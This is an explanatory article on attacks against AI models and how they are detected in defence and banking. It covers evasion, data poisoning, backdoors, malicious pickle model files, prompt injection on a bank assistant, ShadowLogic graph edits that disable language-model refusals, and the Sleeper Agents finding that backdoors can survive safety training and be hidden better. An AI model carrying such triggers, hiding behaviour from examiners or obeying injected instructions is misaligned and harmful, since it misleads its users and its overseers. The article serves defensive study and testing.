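# Detecting attacks on AI systems in defence and financial services

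## Attacks on AI models and where a detector can look

An attack on an AI model is a deliberate attempt to make the model give a wrong output, to alter it, or to copy it. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Researchers fooled simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition. Banks now use models to score card payments and check identities, and armed forces use them to pick out vehicles in aerial images, and in both settings somebody gains when the model is wrong.

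A detector is any test that labels an input, a sequence of queries or a model as suspect. HiddenLayer, which sells detectors, grew out of an attack on a malware classifier. According to the company's own account, *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response* (Avendano, 2022), its founders worked at an antivirus firm in 2019 when an attacker found a universal bypass of the firm's classifier. The attacker could alter a harmful program, from a password stealer to ransomware, so that the classifier passed it as safe.

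### How a small change flips a decision

Take a grey image patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which is 400 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A very simple classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results with a constant, and answers "vehicle" if the total is above zero:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{400} w_i x_i + b$$

Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a picture of a truck scores +0.3. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, but 400 changes together lower it by 0.4, to −0.1, and the answer becomes "no vehicle". On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, each pixel has changed by about five levels, which a person would probably not notice.

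Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If each pixel is equally likely to move up or down by 0.02, the small effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.02 (the square root of 400, times 0.001), a twentieth of the shift the attacker achieved. So a model can do well on noisy pictures and still fail against an attacker, and ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal this weakness.

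The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model give the wrong output. The 0.02 is the perturbation budget, the largest change that a test allows the attacker to make. A neural network is not a plain weighted sum, but near any given picture it behaves enough like one for the same method to work. The attacker computes the gradient to find which direction to change each pixel to move the output the way he wants. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step, while projected gradient descent takes many small ones and brings the picture back within the budget after each.

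Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that works:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ is the altered one. The first term is the squared distance between them. The second term is small once the network scores the attacker's chosen class above all others. The constant $c$, found by binary search, sets the balance between the two terms.

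### The classes of attack

Most of the vocabulary for attacks on AI models comes from two public references. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the March 2025 edition of AI 100-2, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or use), the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. HiddenLayer's alerts cite its techniques by number.

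ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, and adds case studies and countermeasures. In September 2025 it held 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). These counts go out of date quickly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report a move to monthly releases and say that one joint project with industry helped develop, update or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Contributors included Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique. For example, "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Buyers should check the grade before paying for protection against a technique.

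**Evasion** is an attack on a running model using adversarial examples. The ATLAS entry, as reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model*, goes beyond the calculated pixel changes described above to include deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data. Real attackers often don't calculate their changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation, so a detector tuned to the traces of gradient attacks could miss all 100.

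**Poisoning** corrupts a model through the data it learns from. The attacker plants new training examples, alters existing ones or flips their labels. Some poisoning degrades the model overall, while targeted poisoning changes the answer on only a few chosen inputs. Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker has to reach the training data. Most documented cases involve models that their owners kept updating with outside data. In one case, somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service to misclassify that family.

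A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then gave that class to any image with the patch. Researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The model can still pass its accuracy tests when the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

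**Model tampering** means changing a model's file, structure or weights after it is built. NIST's nearest term is "model poisoning", which also covers malicious updates from participants when many parties train one model together. The ATLAS definition in MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* includes changed weights, a changed architecture, and malware that runs when a user loads the model. Model tampering overlaps with data poisoning because an attacker can install a backdoor by either poisoning the data or editing the weights directly, and the finished model may behave the same either way. An investigator needs to know which method was used to decide whether to examine the data supplier or how the file got from builder to user.

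**Model extraction** is copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers to many queries. NIST's definition also includes recovering the architecture and parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact recovery is impossible and that extracting even a functionally equivalent copy takes a prohibitive amount of computation. However, an attacker needs only a copy that performs about as well as the original. Knockoff Nets, an open-source extraction tool, claims to produce a faithful replica for as little as $30, a figure that Avendano repeats without testing it. Attackers often use extraction to prepare for evasion, because they can study the copy at leisure.

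**Prompt injection** targets language models. An attacker hides instructions in text or images that the model will process, to redirect it from its user's task. For example, a line added to a supplier's invoice might instruct a bank's assistant to change the payee's account number. The model is vulnerable because it receives instructions and data through the same channel, a design flaw that has also let attackers insert commands into database queries for decades. NIST calls this form indirect prompt injection and distinguishes it from direct attacks, in which the user tries to get around the model's restrictions.

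The NIST taxonomy also includes attacks that reveal whether a person's record was in the training data and attacks that increase a model's energy use.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of a model's internals, as in the worked example. One with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. There are many levels of access in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

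An attacker can still succeed without access to the model's internals, but more slowly. If the model returns a confidence score, he can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the score changes. If it returns only a label, he can start from an input that already gets the label he wants and change it step by step to resemble the input he wants to pass off, making sure the label stays the same. HopSkipJump, a widely used method of this kind, reduces the number of steps. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

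An attacker may also be able to build an adversarial example without querying the target. Different models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, so an example that fools one often fools another. The attacker can therefore train a substitute model, use white-box methods to build an example against it, and send the target only that one input. This is called a transfer attack, and it leaves little evidence in the target's logs.

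### Four places to look

Before a model is used, an examiner can search its file for executable code, compare it with a trusted copy, test its accuracy or try to reconstruct a trigger. The examiner can also inspect the training data if it is available. Standard performance figures usually show poisoning that degrades the whole model, but not targeted poisoning. In the ATLAS technique described in MITRE D3FEND's *Corrupt AI Model*, an attacker deliberately breaks a malicious file so that a scanner cannot fully unpack it. The harmful code may still run before the file fails to load.

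A detector can check each input, such as an image, payment or document, for signs of manipulation. It needs no history and can act before the model answers, so unlike a monitor of query sequences, it has a chance of stopping a transfer attack at the first attempt. However, because it examines only one input at a time, it has less evidence to work with than any other kind of detector.

A detector can examine a sequence of queries, since each query in an attack may look innocent on its own. An attacker searching for a model's decision boundary sends many inputs that differ only slightly, and one copying a model sends traffic unlike that of ordinary customers. HiddenLayer's runtime monitor, which watches the inputs and outputs of a model in use and raises alarms, is partly based on this idea.

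A detector can check whether a model's output or action is consistent with other evidence. A second sensor's reading may conflict with an image classifier's result, a cardholder may dispute a payment, or an assistant that should be summarising an invoice may try to send money. Some of this evidence arrives too late to prevent the initial loss, but it can still prevent later losses.

The table follows from how each attack works. It does not report measured detection rates, and "sometimes" covers a wide range.

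| Attack class | Model before use | Single input | Sequence of queries | Output or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No: the model is intact | Sometimes, if the change leaves a trace | Yes if the attacker searches by querying; no for a transfer attack | Sometimes, if other evidence contradicts the answer |
| Poisoning | Sometimes, through the training data or a fall in accuracy | Rarely | Sometimes, if the poison arrives in live traffic used for retraining | General damage shows; targeted errors seldom do |
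| Backdoor | Sometimes, mainly for fixed triggers | Sometimes, if the trigger stands out | Rarely: one triggered input is enough | Sometimes, if other evidence contradicts the answer |
| Model tampering | Yes for embedded code or a mismatch with a trusted copy; otherwise sometimes | No, unless the tampering installed a trigger | No | Sometimes, if answers to known test inputs change |
| Model extraction | No | Rarely: each query can look normal | Yes, the main place | No: the answers are correct |
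| Prompt injection | No | Sometimes, in the text or image itself | Sometimes, if the attacker makes repeated attempts | Yes if the action departs from the user's task; a subtly false answer is harder |

No single column in the table covers every attack. A company that buys only a file scanner has no defence against evasion, and one that buys only a query monitor cannot detect a backdoor until somebody uses it, and may miss it even then.

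### Two example systems

Two invented systems show how much depends on the setting. The costs given for them are assumptions.

The first is a **card-fraud model**, which scores each card payment so that the bank can decline those above a threshold. The attacker has stolen card details and sees only whether a payment goes through. He can choose the amount, the merchant, the time and perhaps the device, but he cannot change the cardholder's past spending. The features also depend on one another, so changing the amount changes the day's total. Work on network-security models has found that attacks designed for images, where the attacker can change every pixel independently, produce impossible inputs under constraints like these.

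If a stolen card costs a thief $20 and the bank blocks it after five declined attempts, each failed attempt costs him about $4. A search that took 500 declined queries would use up 100 cards, or $2,000. If a successful payment is worth $400, the disguise he found would have to work on six more cards before he made a profit. He does better if he can query a scoring service directly. HiddenLayer's staff attacked a card-fraud model that way with HopSkipJump, using Microsoft's Counterfit toolkit, and Avendano reports that they produced transactions that passed the fraud check. That result applies to a thief with a stolen card only to the extent that he can get similar access. For the bank, one missed attack costs about $400 plus the handling of the dispute. The loss is small and measurable, and the bank learns of it within weeks, when the customer complains.

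The other system is a **vehicle recogniser**. A drone photographs the ground, and a model draws a box around each vehicle and labels its type. The attackers are the forces on the ground. They normally can't see the model's outputs or send it queries, so they work from a substitute model trained on public aerial images, unless they capture a drone and recover the original. They can change what the drone photographs but can't edit the image file. Physical methods listed in ATLAS text republished by MISP, an open project for sharing threat information, include printed adversarial patterns, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers or other lights that disturb the sensor.

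The attacker's pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. It also has to fool the model in many candidate boxes at different scales, which is harder than changing one label. He may also have acted long before the flight, if the developer built the recogniser on a downloaded model that already contained a backdoor. Researchers have shown that backdoors can survive further training on a later user's own data.

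An attacker who fails to hide a truck with a pattern may lose the truck and its crew, and may never learn whether the pattern failed or somebody saw the truck by other means. If the defender misses an attack, it may fail to detect a missile launcher or use an expensive weapon on a decoy. Nobody files a complaint that would reveal the miss, so the armed force may have to judge its detector almost entirely on tests made in advance, whereas the bank can count its misses and correct its detector.

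### Detection rates and the adaptive attacker

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flags everything catches every attack. Carlini and Wagner tested two existing detectors trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they found that a detection rate of 70% came with a false alarm rate of 40%. Because attacks make up only a small share of all inputs (the base rate), false alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the false alarm rate is much lower.

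The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal without being stopped. It can be lower than the share that goes undetected, because an undetected attack can still fail. On handwritten digits, one of the two detectors flagged 98.5% of attacks, and the model still classified half of the remaining 1.5% correctly, so about 0.75% succeeded.

Those attacks came from somebody who did not know that the detector existed, whereas an adaptive attacker designs the attack to evade it. Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected model with full knowledge of it (white-box access) and succeeded every time. The detector's only effect was to make them change the images about 10% more, raising the average distance between original and altered image from 2.05 to 2.26. A card thief will not have white-box access, but the drop from catching 98.5% of attacks to stopping none is reason enough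 to ask what the attacker knew whenever a detection rate is advertised.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

A resistant (or robust) model gives the right answer to a manipulated input, but the attack may go unnoticed. A detector leaves the model unchanged and raises an alarm. A person or another system then has to respond, for example by declining a payment, slowing the user's queries down or sending an image to an analyst.

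The main way to build resistance is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them with their correct labels. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input and can guarantee that answer for changes up to a certain size. Both usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and adversarial training is expensive. Avendano cites these drawbacks in favour of detection, arguing that resistance complicates the model without addressing the fact that somebody is attacking it. The drawbacks are real, but the argument comes from a company that sells detection.

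Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them, so testing single inputs is no easier than making the model resistant. This result does not directly apply to checking a query log or comparing the model file with a trusted copy, because both use evidence that the input alone does not contain. An attacker can still evade the log by not querying the model, and the file comparison by corrupting the model before anyone makes the trusted copy.

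## Checking a model for tampering before it is installed

Most banks and armed forces download at least some of their models, often from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and adapt them with their own data. A harmful download may contain code that attacks the computer that opens it, or it may contain a backdoor. Scanners detect attack code fairly well because it has to be somewhere in the file. A backdoor is much harder to find because it can consist only of slight changes to some of the model's millions of weights.

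### Model files that run code

A model file has to hold the weights and enough description for a program to rebuild the model. Pickle, the storage format built into the Python programming language, does this with a list of instructions that a small interpreter carries out as it loads the file. One instruction imports a Python function by name, and another calls it. Machine-learning libraries need these instructions to rebuild their own objects, but the interpreter will call any function, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker's code can therefore run as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model processes any input.

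*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have warned about the pickle format's security risks since 2011, and that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a remote connection for the attacker. The format was still common in March 2025, when about 45% of the repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model, and users downloaded from pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month.

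Hugging Face released a safer format, SafeTensors, in 2022. It stores only the weight values, so the file contains nothing to execute, and the program that loads it must supply the model's structure from its own code. Developers of large language models now mostly publish in SafeTensors or another safe format. However, Kellas and colleagues found that people who publish adapted versions of those models sometimes include a pickle file with their training settings. A buyer who checks only the main weights file can still be attacked through that pickle file.

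### What file scanners catch and miss

A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and checks them against a denylist of dangerous ones. A dynamic scanner loads the file on an isolated machine and records the system calls made during loading. A restricted loader replaces the normal pickle interpreter with one that blocks calls to any function not on an allowlist. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, now uses a restricted loader by default.

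Kellas and colleagues ran four tools on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for testing, and 252 legitimate ones. Their own tool, PickleBall, reads the source code of the library used to make a model and works out which functions a legitimate model from that library would need.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught or blocked (of 84) | Legitimate models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
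|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scan with a denylist | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scan | 44 (52%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One fixed allowlist | 84 (100%) | 95 (38%) |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |

(One sentence in the paper puts ModelScan's false alarms at none, which contradicts the count of 16 given elsewhere in it.)

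The tools miss harmful models mostly because their lists are incomplete. Five of the nine harmful models that ModelScan passed used functions missing from its denylist, and three fetched their harmful part only while running. ModelTracer flags four kinds of system call but ignores file reads and writes, so it missed models that did their damage that way. Nobody can list every dangerous function in advance, and an attacker can keep revising a file and testing it against a public scanner until it passes.

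Allowlists avoid this problem but block legitimate models, so people switch them off. Flair, a popular text-processing library, disables PyTorch's restricted loader because none of its models would load otherwise. The 38% in the table probably overstates how often a typical buyer would run into blocked models. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15% had at least one model that the loader would have refused.

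*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports attacks that evaded PyTorch's restricted loader, which previously had a perfect score, as well as ten scanners and four model repositories. It is sensible to open a model file on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data, even if the file has passed every scan, and to convert it to a weights-only format there.

HiddenLayer says in its product descriptions that its scanner, Model Scanner, looks for embedded malware, known vulnerabilities, signs of a backdoor such as unexpected network calls, and tampering or corruption in the model's layers and tensors (the arrays that hold the weights). That is a broader set of checks than ModelScan's. But Kellas and colleagues did not include Model Scanner in their comparison, so it has no figure comparable to ModelScan's 89%. A buyer could ask HiddenLayer to run it on the same 336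 models.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature shows whether a file has changed since somebody signed it. The developer computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if a single weight changes, for each model file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The buyer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025 Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a library that does this for models, through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

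A signature check detects a model file that an attacker has swapped on a download site or on the buyer's own server, provided the buyer checks the signature every time he loads the model, not just at delivery. The buyer also has to check whose signature it is, because an attacker can upload a model under a name one letter away from a famous one and give it a valid signature with his own key.

Like a trusted copy, a signature is no help against a backdoor that somebody planted before the developer signed.

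### Backdoors in the computational graph

Many model formats store a computational graph as well as the weights. The graph lists the model's operations, such as multiplying by a weight matrix, and the order in which data flows through them. HiddenLayer has shown that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the graph, a technique it calls ShadowLogic. The attacker adds operations that check the input for a trigger and change the output if they find it. These are ordinary mathematical operations that the format allows, so a scanner that searches for executable code does not detect them.

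HiddenLayer claims that the backdoor survives fine-tuning (further training on the buyer's own data). This is plausible because the backdoor is in the model's list of operations, which fine-tuning normally leaves unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, so a backdoor trained into them can fade. Ring and Divyanshu (2025) say in *Persistent Backdoors* that a ShadowLogic backdoor also survives conversion between model formats. Both claims come from HiddenLayer, which discovered the technique and sells a scanner.

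HiddenLayer's researchers have also applied ShadowLogic to language models. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) altered the graphs of two small open models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, so that a trigger phrase switched off the models' refusals. The attack succeeded on more than 60% of malicious requests. The researchers also disguised the added operations as standard parts of the model.

TrojAI, the US intelligence community's programme on backdoors, deliberately excluded this kind. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) argues that most models follow a published architecture, so a buyer can compare the model's graph with the published one and demand an explanation for every difference. Disguising the added operations slows this comparison, but they still have to be in the graph. A buyer can also take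 only the weights from the supplier and load them into an architecture built from code the buyer trusts, which leaves out any added operations. Neither method is possible if the supplier keeps the architecture secret.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A backdoor trained into the weights adds no code or operations to the model. The best-known way to look for one is *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. Making a normal classifier label every picture a lorry requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor that leads to "lorry". The examiner therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put every picture in a given class, repeats this for each class, and checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small patch.

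He needs the weights and a set of clean pictures, but he doesn't need to know the trigger. A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern $\Delta$, which gives the new colours, and a mask $m$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel according to how strongly the pattern covers it. Stamping the trigger on a picture $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

For each class $t$ the examiner then uses gradients to solve

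$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the stamped pictures to class $t$. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it penalises large triggers. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs to keep the mask as small as possible while the model still assigns nearly all the pictures to class $t$. The sum of the finished mask's values, $L_t$, is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers.

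The last step is to decide what counts as abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a single extreme value barely affects. It is the median distance of the totals from their own median, and it gives each class an anomaly index:

$$a_t = \frac{|L_t - \mathrm{median}(L)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the same scale as standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its total is below the median.

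Suppose the vehicle recogniser's labelling stage has seven classes, and the smallest triggers cover 88 pixels for car, 92 for van, 97 for bus, 101 for tractor, 105 for tank, 110 for missile launcher and 24 for lorry. The median is 97. The distances from it are 9, 5, 0, 4, 8, 13 and 73, and their median is 8, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 8, or about 11.86. Lorry's index is 73 / 11.86, or about 6.2, and the method flags it. The next highest is missile launcher at 1.1. The examiner can now inspect the lorry trigger, a patch of about 5 by 5 pixels, and try it on new pictures. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, every infected model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2.

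The same arithmetic fails for the card-fraud model, which has only two classes, fraud and legitimate. With two totals, both are equally far from the median, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the triggers is. Someone testing a two-class model has to compare it with other models of the same kind instead.

Reese and colleagues point out that this family of methods, which they call trigger inversion, assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, so it can miss a faint tint over the whole picture. If a backdoor works only on one class, such as missile launchers, the examiner has to search every pair of original and target class, which takes 42 searches for seven classes instead of seven. Clean models also sometimes cause false alarms because they have learned shortcuts. For example, if nearly every training photograph of a tractor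 included a ploughed field, adding a patch of furrows may make the model classify other vehicles as tractors.

### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

The most extensive test of such methods is TrojAI, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US research agency, started in 2020. "Trojan" here means a backdoor. In each round, the evaluators trained a batch of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and gave the research teams a labelled sample. The teams built detectors and submitted them to a server at NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. The evaluators used a third batch, also secret, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test server. The rounds moved from image classifiers to text, object detection, malware detection and finally language models. The labelled sample shrank in later rounds, sometimes to one clean model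 and one with a backdoor.

The results below are AUC values. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A buyer cannot tell from an AUC value what detection rate to expect at an acceptable false alarm rate.

Trigger inversion and weight analysis did best. Trigger inversion scored between 0.90 and 0.93 in the image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021 for the strongest team, and between 0.92 and 0.95 in most text rounds. Weight analysis computes statistics of a model's weights, such as their spread, and trains a second model to tell clean models from backdoored ones. It is quick and uses no input data, but it needs a collection of clean and backdoored models to learn from, and it gets worse as models grow.

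The object-detection rounds are the closest match to a drone's vehicle recogniser. Each candidate box in an image multiplies the possibilities a scanner has to search. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while the rules of one round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner built by a team at Purdue University, starts with all the boxes and quickly narrows the search to the ones that respond most. It finished in a few hundred seconds and reached an AUC of 0.93 in the harder of two rounds, compared with 0.75 for weight analysis.

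The malware rounds are more relevant to fraud detection, because some of those models take a table of features as input, as a fraud model does. In one round, each PDF document was represented as a list of 135 numbers. The evaluators gave some harmless documents a chosen combination of values and left their labels correct, so that the model learned to treat the combination as a sign of safety. A fraudster could try the same with small, genuine payments. Weight analysis detected the backdoored models with an AUC of 0.99, but it reached only 0.72 on models that classify network traffic. A bank would also have to train its own set of clean and backdoored fraud models before it could use the method.

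Detectors often did well only on the kind of model they had been built for. When the evaluators took detectors from three image rounds and tested each on models from the other two, several of the best performers did poorly. A later analysis found that many detectors still worked on a new architecture but were very sensitive to training choices such as the learning rate. A score from one TrojAI round is therefore weak evidence about a supplier's model unless the supplier trained it in much the same way as the models in that round.

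### Finding triggers in language models

Neural Cleanse can't be applied directly to text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts, and there are too many possible phrases to try. BAIT, a method from the Purdue team, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. If a backdoored language model always gives the same hidden sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely, even after a harmless prompt. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as a first word, lets the model continue, and flags the model if the continuation is abnormally probable across many prompts.

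On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for the older methods that the team adapted for comparison. In TrojAI's language-model round it scored 1.00. Yet in the summary of the same report, Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis". The high scores don't contradict this, because they were achieved under limited conditions. BAIT depends on a backdoor having a fixed hidden output, and a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code doesn't produce one fixed sentence. The programme tested no models with more than about seven billion parameters, and the round included only backdoored models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time.

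To test how much that last condition mattered, the evaluators ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier question-answering round, less reliable triggers lowered most detectors' AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can try a trigger on thousands of payments may accept one that works half the time, and such a backdoor may be harder to find.

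Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. Language models tend to memorise unusual training text, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how strangely the model behaves when they appear in a prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

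*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) describes a method that can suggest what triggers a hidden behaviour, but the examiner has to confirm it. The method was tested on a Llama 2 model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt opens with the word "deployment" in a special format. It ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest, although none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, placing a request between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* unlocked harmful answers, and the method pointed to requests disguised as old-fashioned role play. An analyst can try variations on such a hint by hand, but still has to distinguish it from the other odd themes that a search of a clean model might produce.

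### Screening the training data

A buyer who has the training data, or who trains the model, can check the data for poisoned examples. Simple checks, run before training, look for duplicates, labels that disagree with the content, and rare strings that recur in unrelated documents. A more elaborate check, activation clustering, is run after training. The examiner takes all the examples with one label, records how the network's last hidden layer responds to each, and sorts the responses into two groups. If the examples labelled "lorry" include real lorries and a few hundred launchers with a patch, the network probably relies on different features to identify each, and the launchers end up in a separate, smaller group.

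This works less well if the attacker leaves the labels correct, as in the PDF round, because each example then looks fine on its own. Screening has also failed on the preference data that developers use to teach language models good behaviour. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.5% of this data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detection did not stop it.

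The share of poisoned data may be the wrong thing to monitor. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues). They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each with a normal opening, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

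One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. An attacker therefore does not need to know how large the next model will be to decide how many poisoned web pages to publish.

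The number of poisoned documents that get past screening therefore matters more than the percentage caught. If a filter removes 90% of them, the attacker needs to plant 2,500, which is still not many. But writing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers did not establish that the number of documents needed stays constant for more damaging behaviours or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Poisoning also becomes harder if developers choose their sources by hand, as a bank that trains on its own payment records largely does.

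### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detectors rely on the attacker leaving some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that attackers don't always have to leave one. In one of their examples, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans, and the company wants to be able to sell approvals.

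A company can hide a backdoor in a loan-approval model by using a digital signature scheme, the same mathematics that protects a signed model file. It adds a check that makes the model approve the loan if certain insignificant details in an application make up a valid signature on the rest. Otherwise the model answers as before. Only someone with the company's secret key can produce such a signature. An examiner could send applications for years without triggering the check, because nobody can forge a signature by guessing.

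In formal terms, let $f$ be the honest model and $\tilde f$ the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $T$ that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

$$\big|\Pr[T(f)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde f)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

where $n$ is the length of the secret key and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. So every practical test gives almost the same result for both models.

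The scope of this result depends on what the examiner can see. If the examiner has only black-box access, the result applies to any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as most of online banking already does. An examiner who can open the model, however, could notice the signature check. The proof for white-box access covers only particular methods that build a model on randomly chosen features, and it needs stronger assumptions. The main construction assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. Under these conditions, an attacker can use the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, and even an examiner with the weights and the training data can't detect it.

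Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This means that no method can find every backdoor, so a supplier that says its scanner has shown a model to be free of backdoors is claiming too much. However, TrojAI's teams found many of the backdoors that attackers plant in practice, and nobody has proved the white-box result for ordinary deep networks.

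### Provenance, retraining and independent tests

A buyer can partly make up for this with information from outside the model. If the supplier adapted a public model, the buyer should ask which one and get a copy from its original publisher. TrojAI's evaluators found backdoors much easier to detect in models that all came from one known source, because a detector could examine just the difference between a model's weights and the source's. A buyer can require the supplier to name the original model in the contract, which places little burden on an honest supplier.

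Retraining can weaken a backdoor that nobody has found. TrojAI measured this with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10% and accuracy drops from 95% to 92%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.87. The best method for image classifiers reached at least 0.94, although it had learned from other backdoored models of the same kind. The highest score for language models on the leaderboard shown in the report was 0.52. Ordinary safety training is even less dependable. In Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, backdoors survived safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to hide its backdoor better.

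In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that a buyer can remove backdoors without first finding them, even undetectable ones, if the correct answers follow a sufficiently regular mathematical rule, such as one close to a linear function. The correct answers for identifying missile launchers in images are very unlikely to follow such a rule, though those for a few credit-scoring problems might come close.

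Independent tests should use data that the supplier has never seen. These tests won't find a trigger that nobody thinks to try, but testers can also compare the model with one that a different developer trained on different data. The two models are unlikely to share a backdoor, so an input on which they disagree sharply should be examined more closely. They will also disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering, and the second model adds to the cost of testing.

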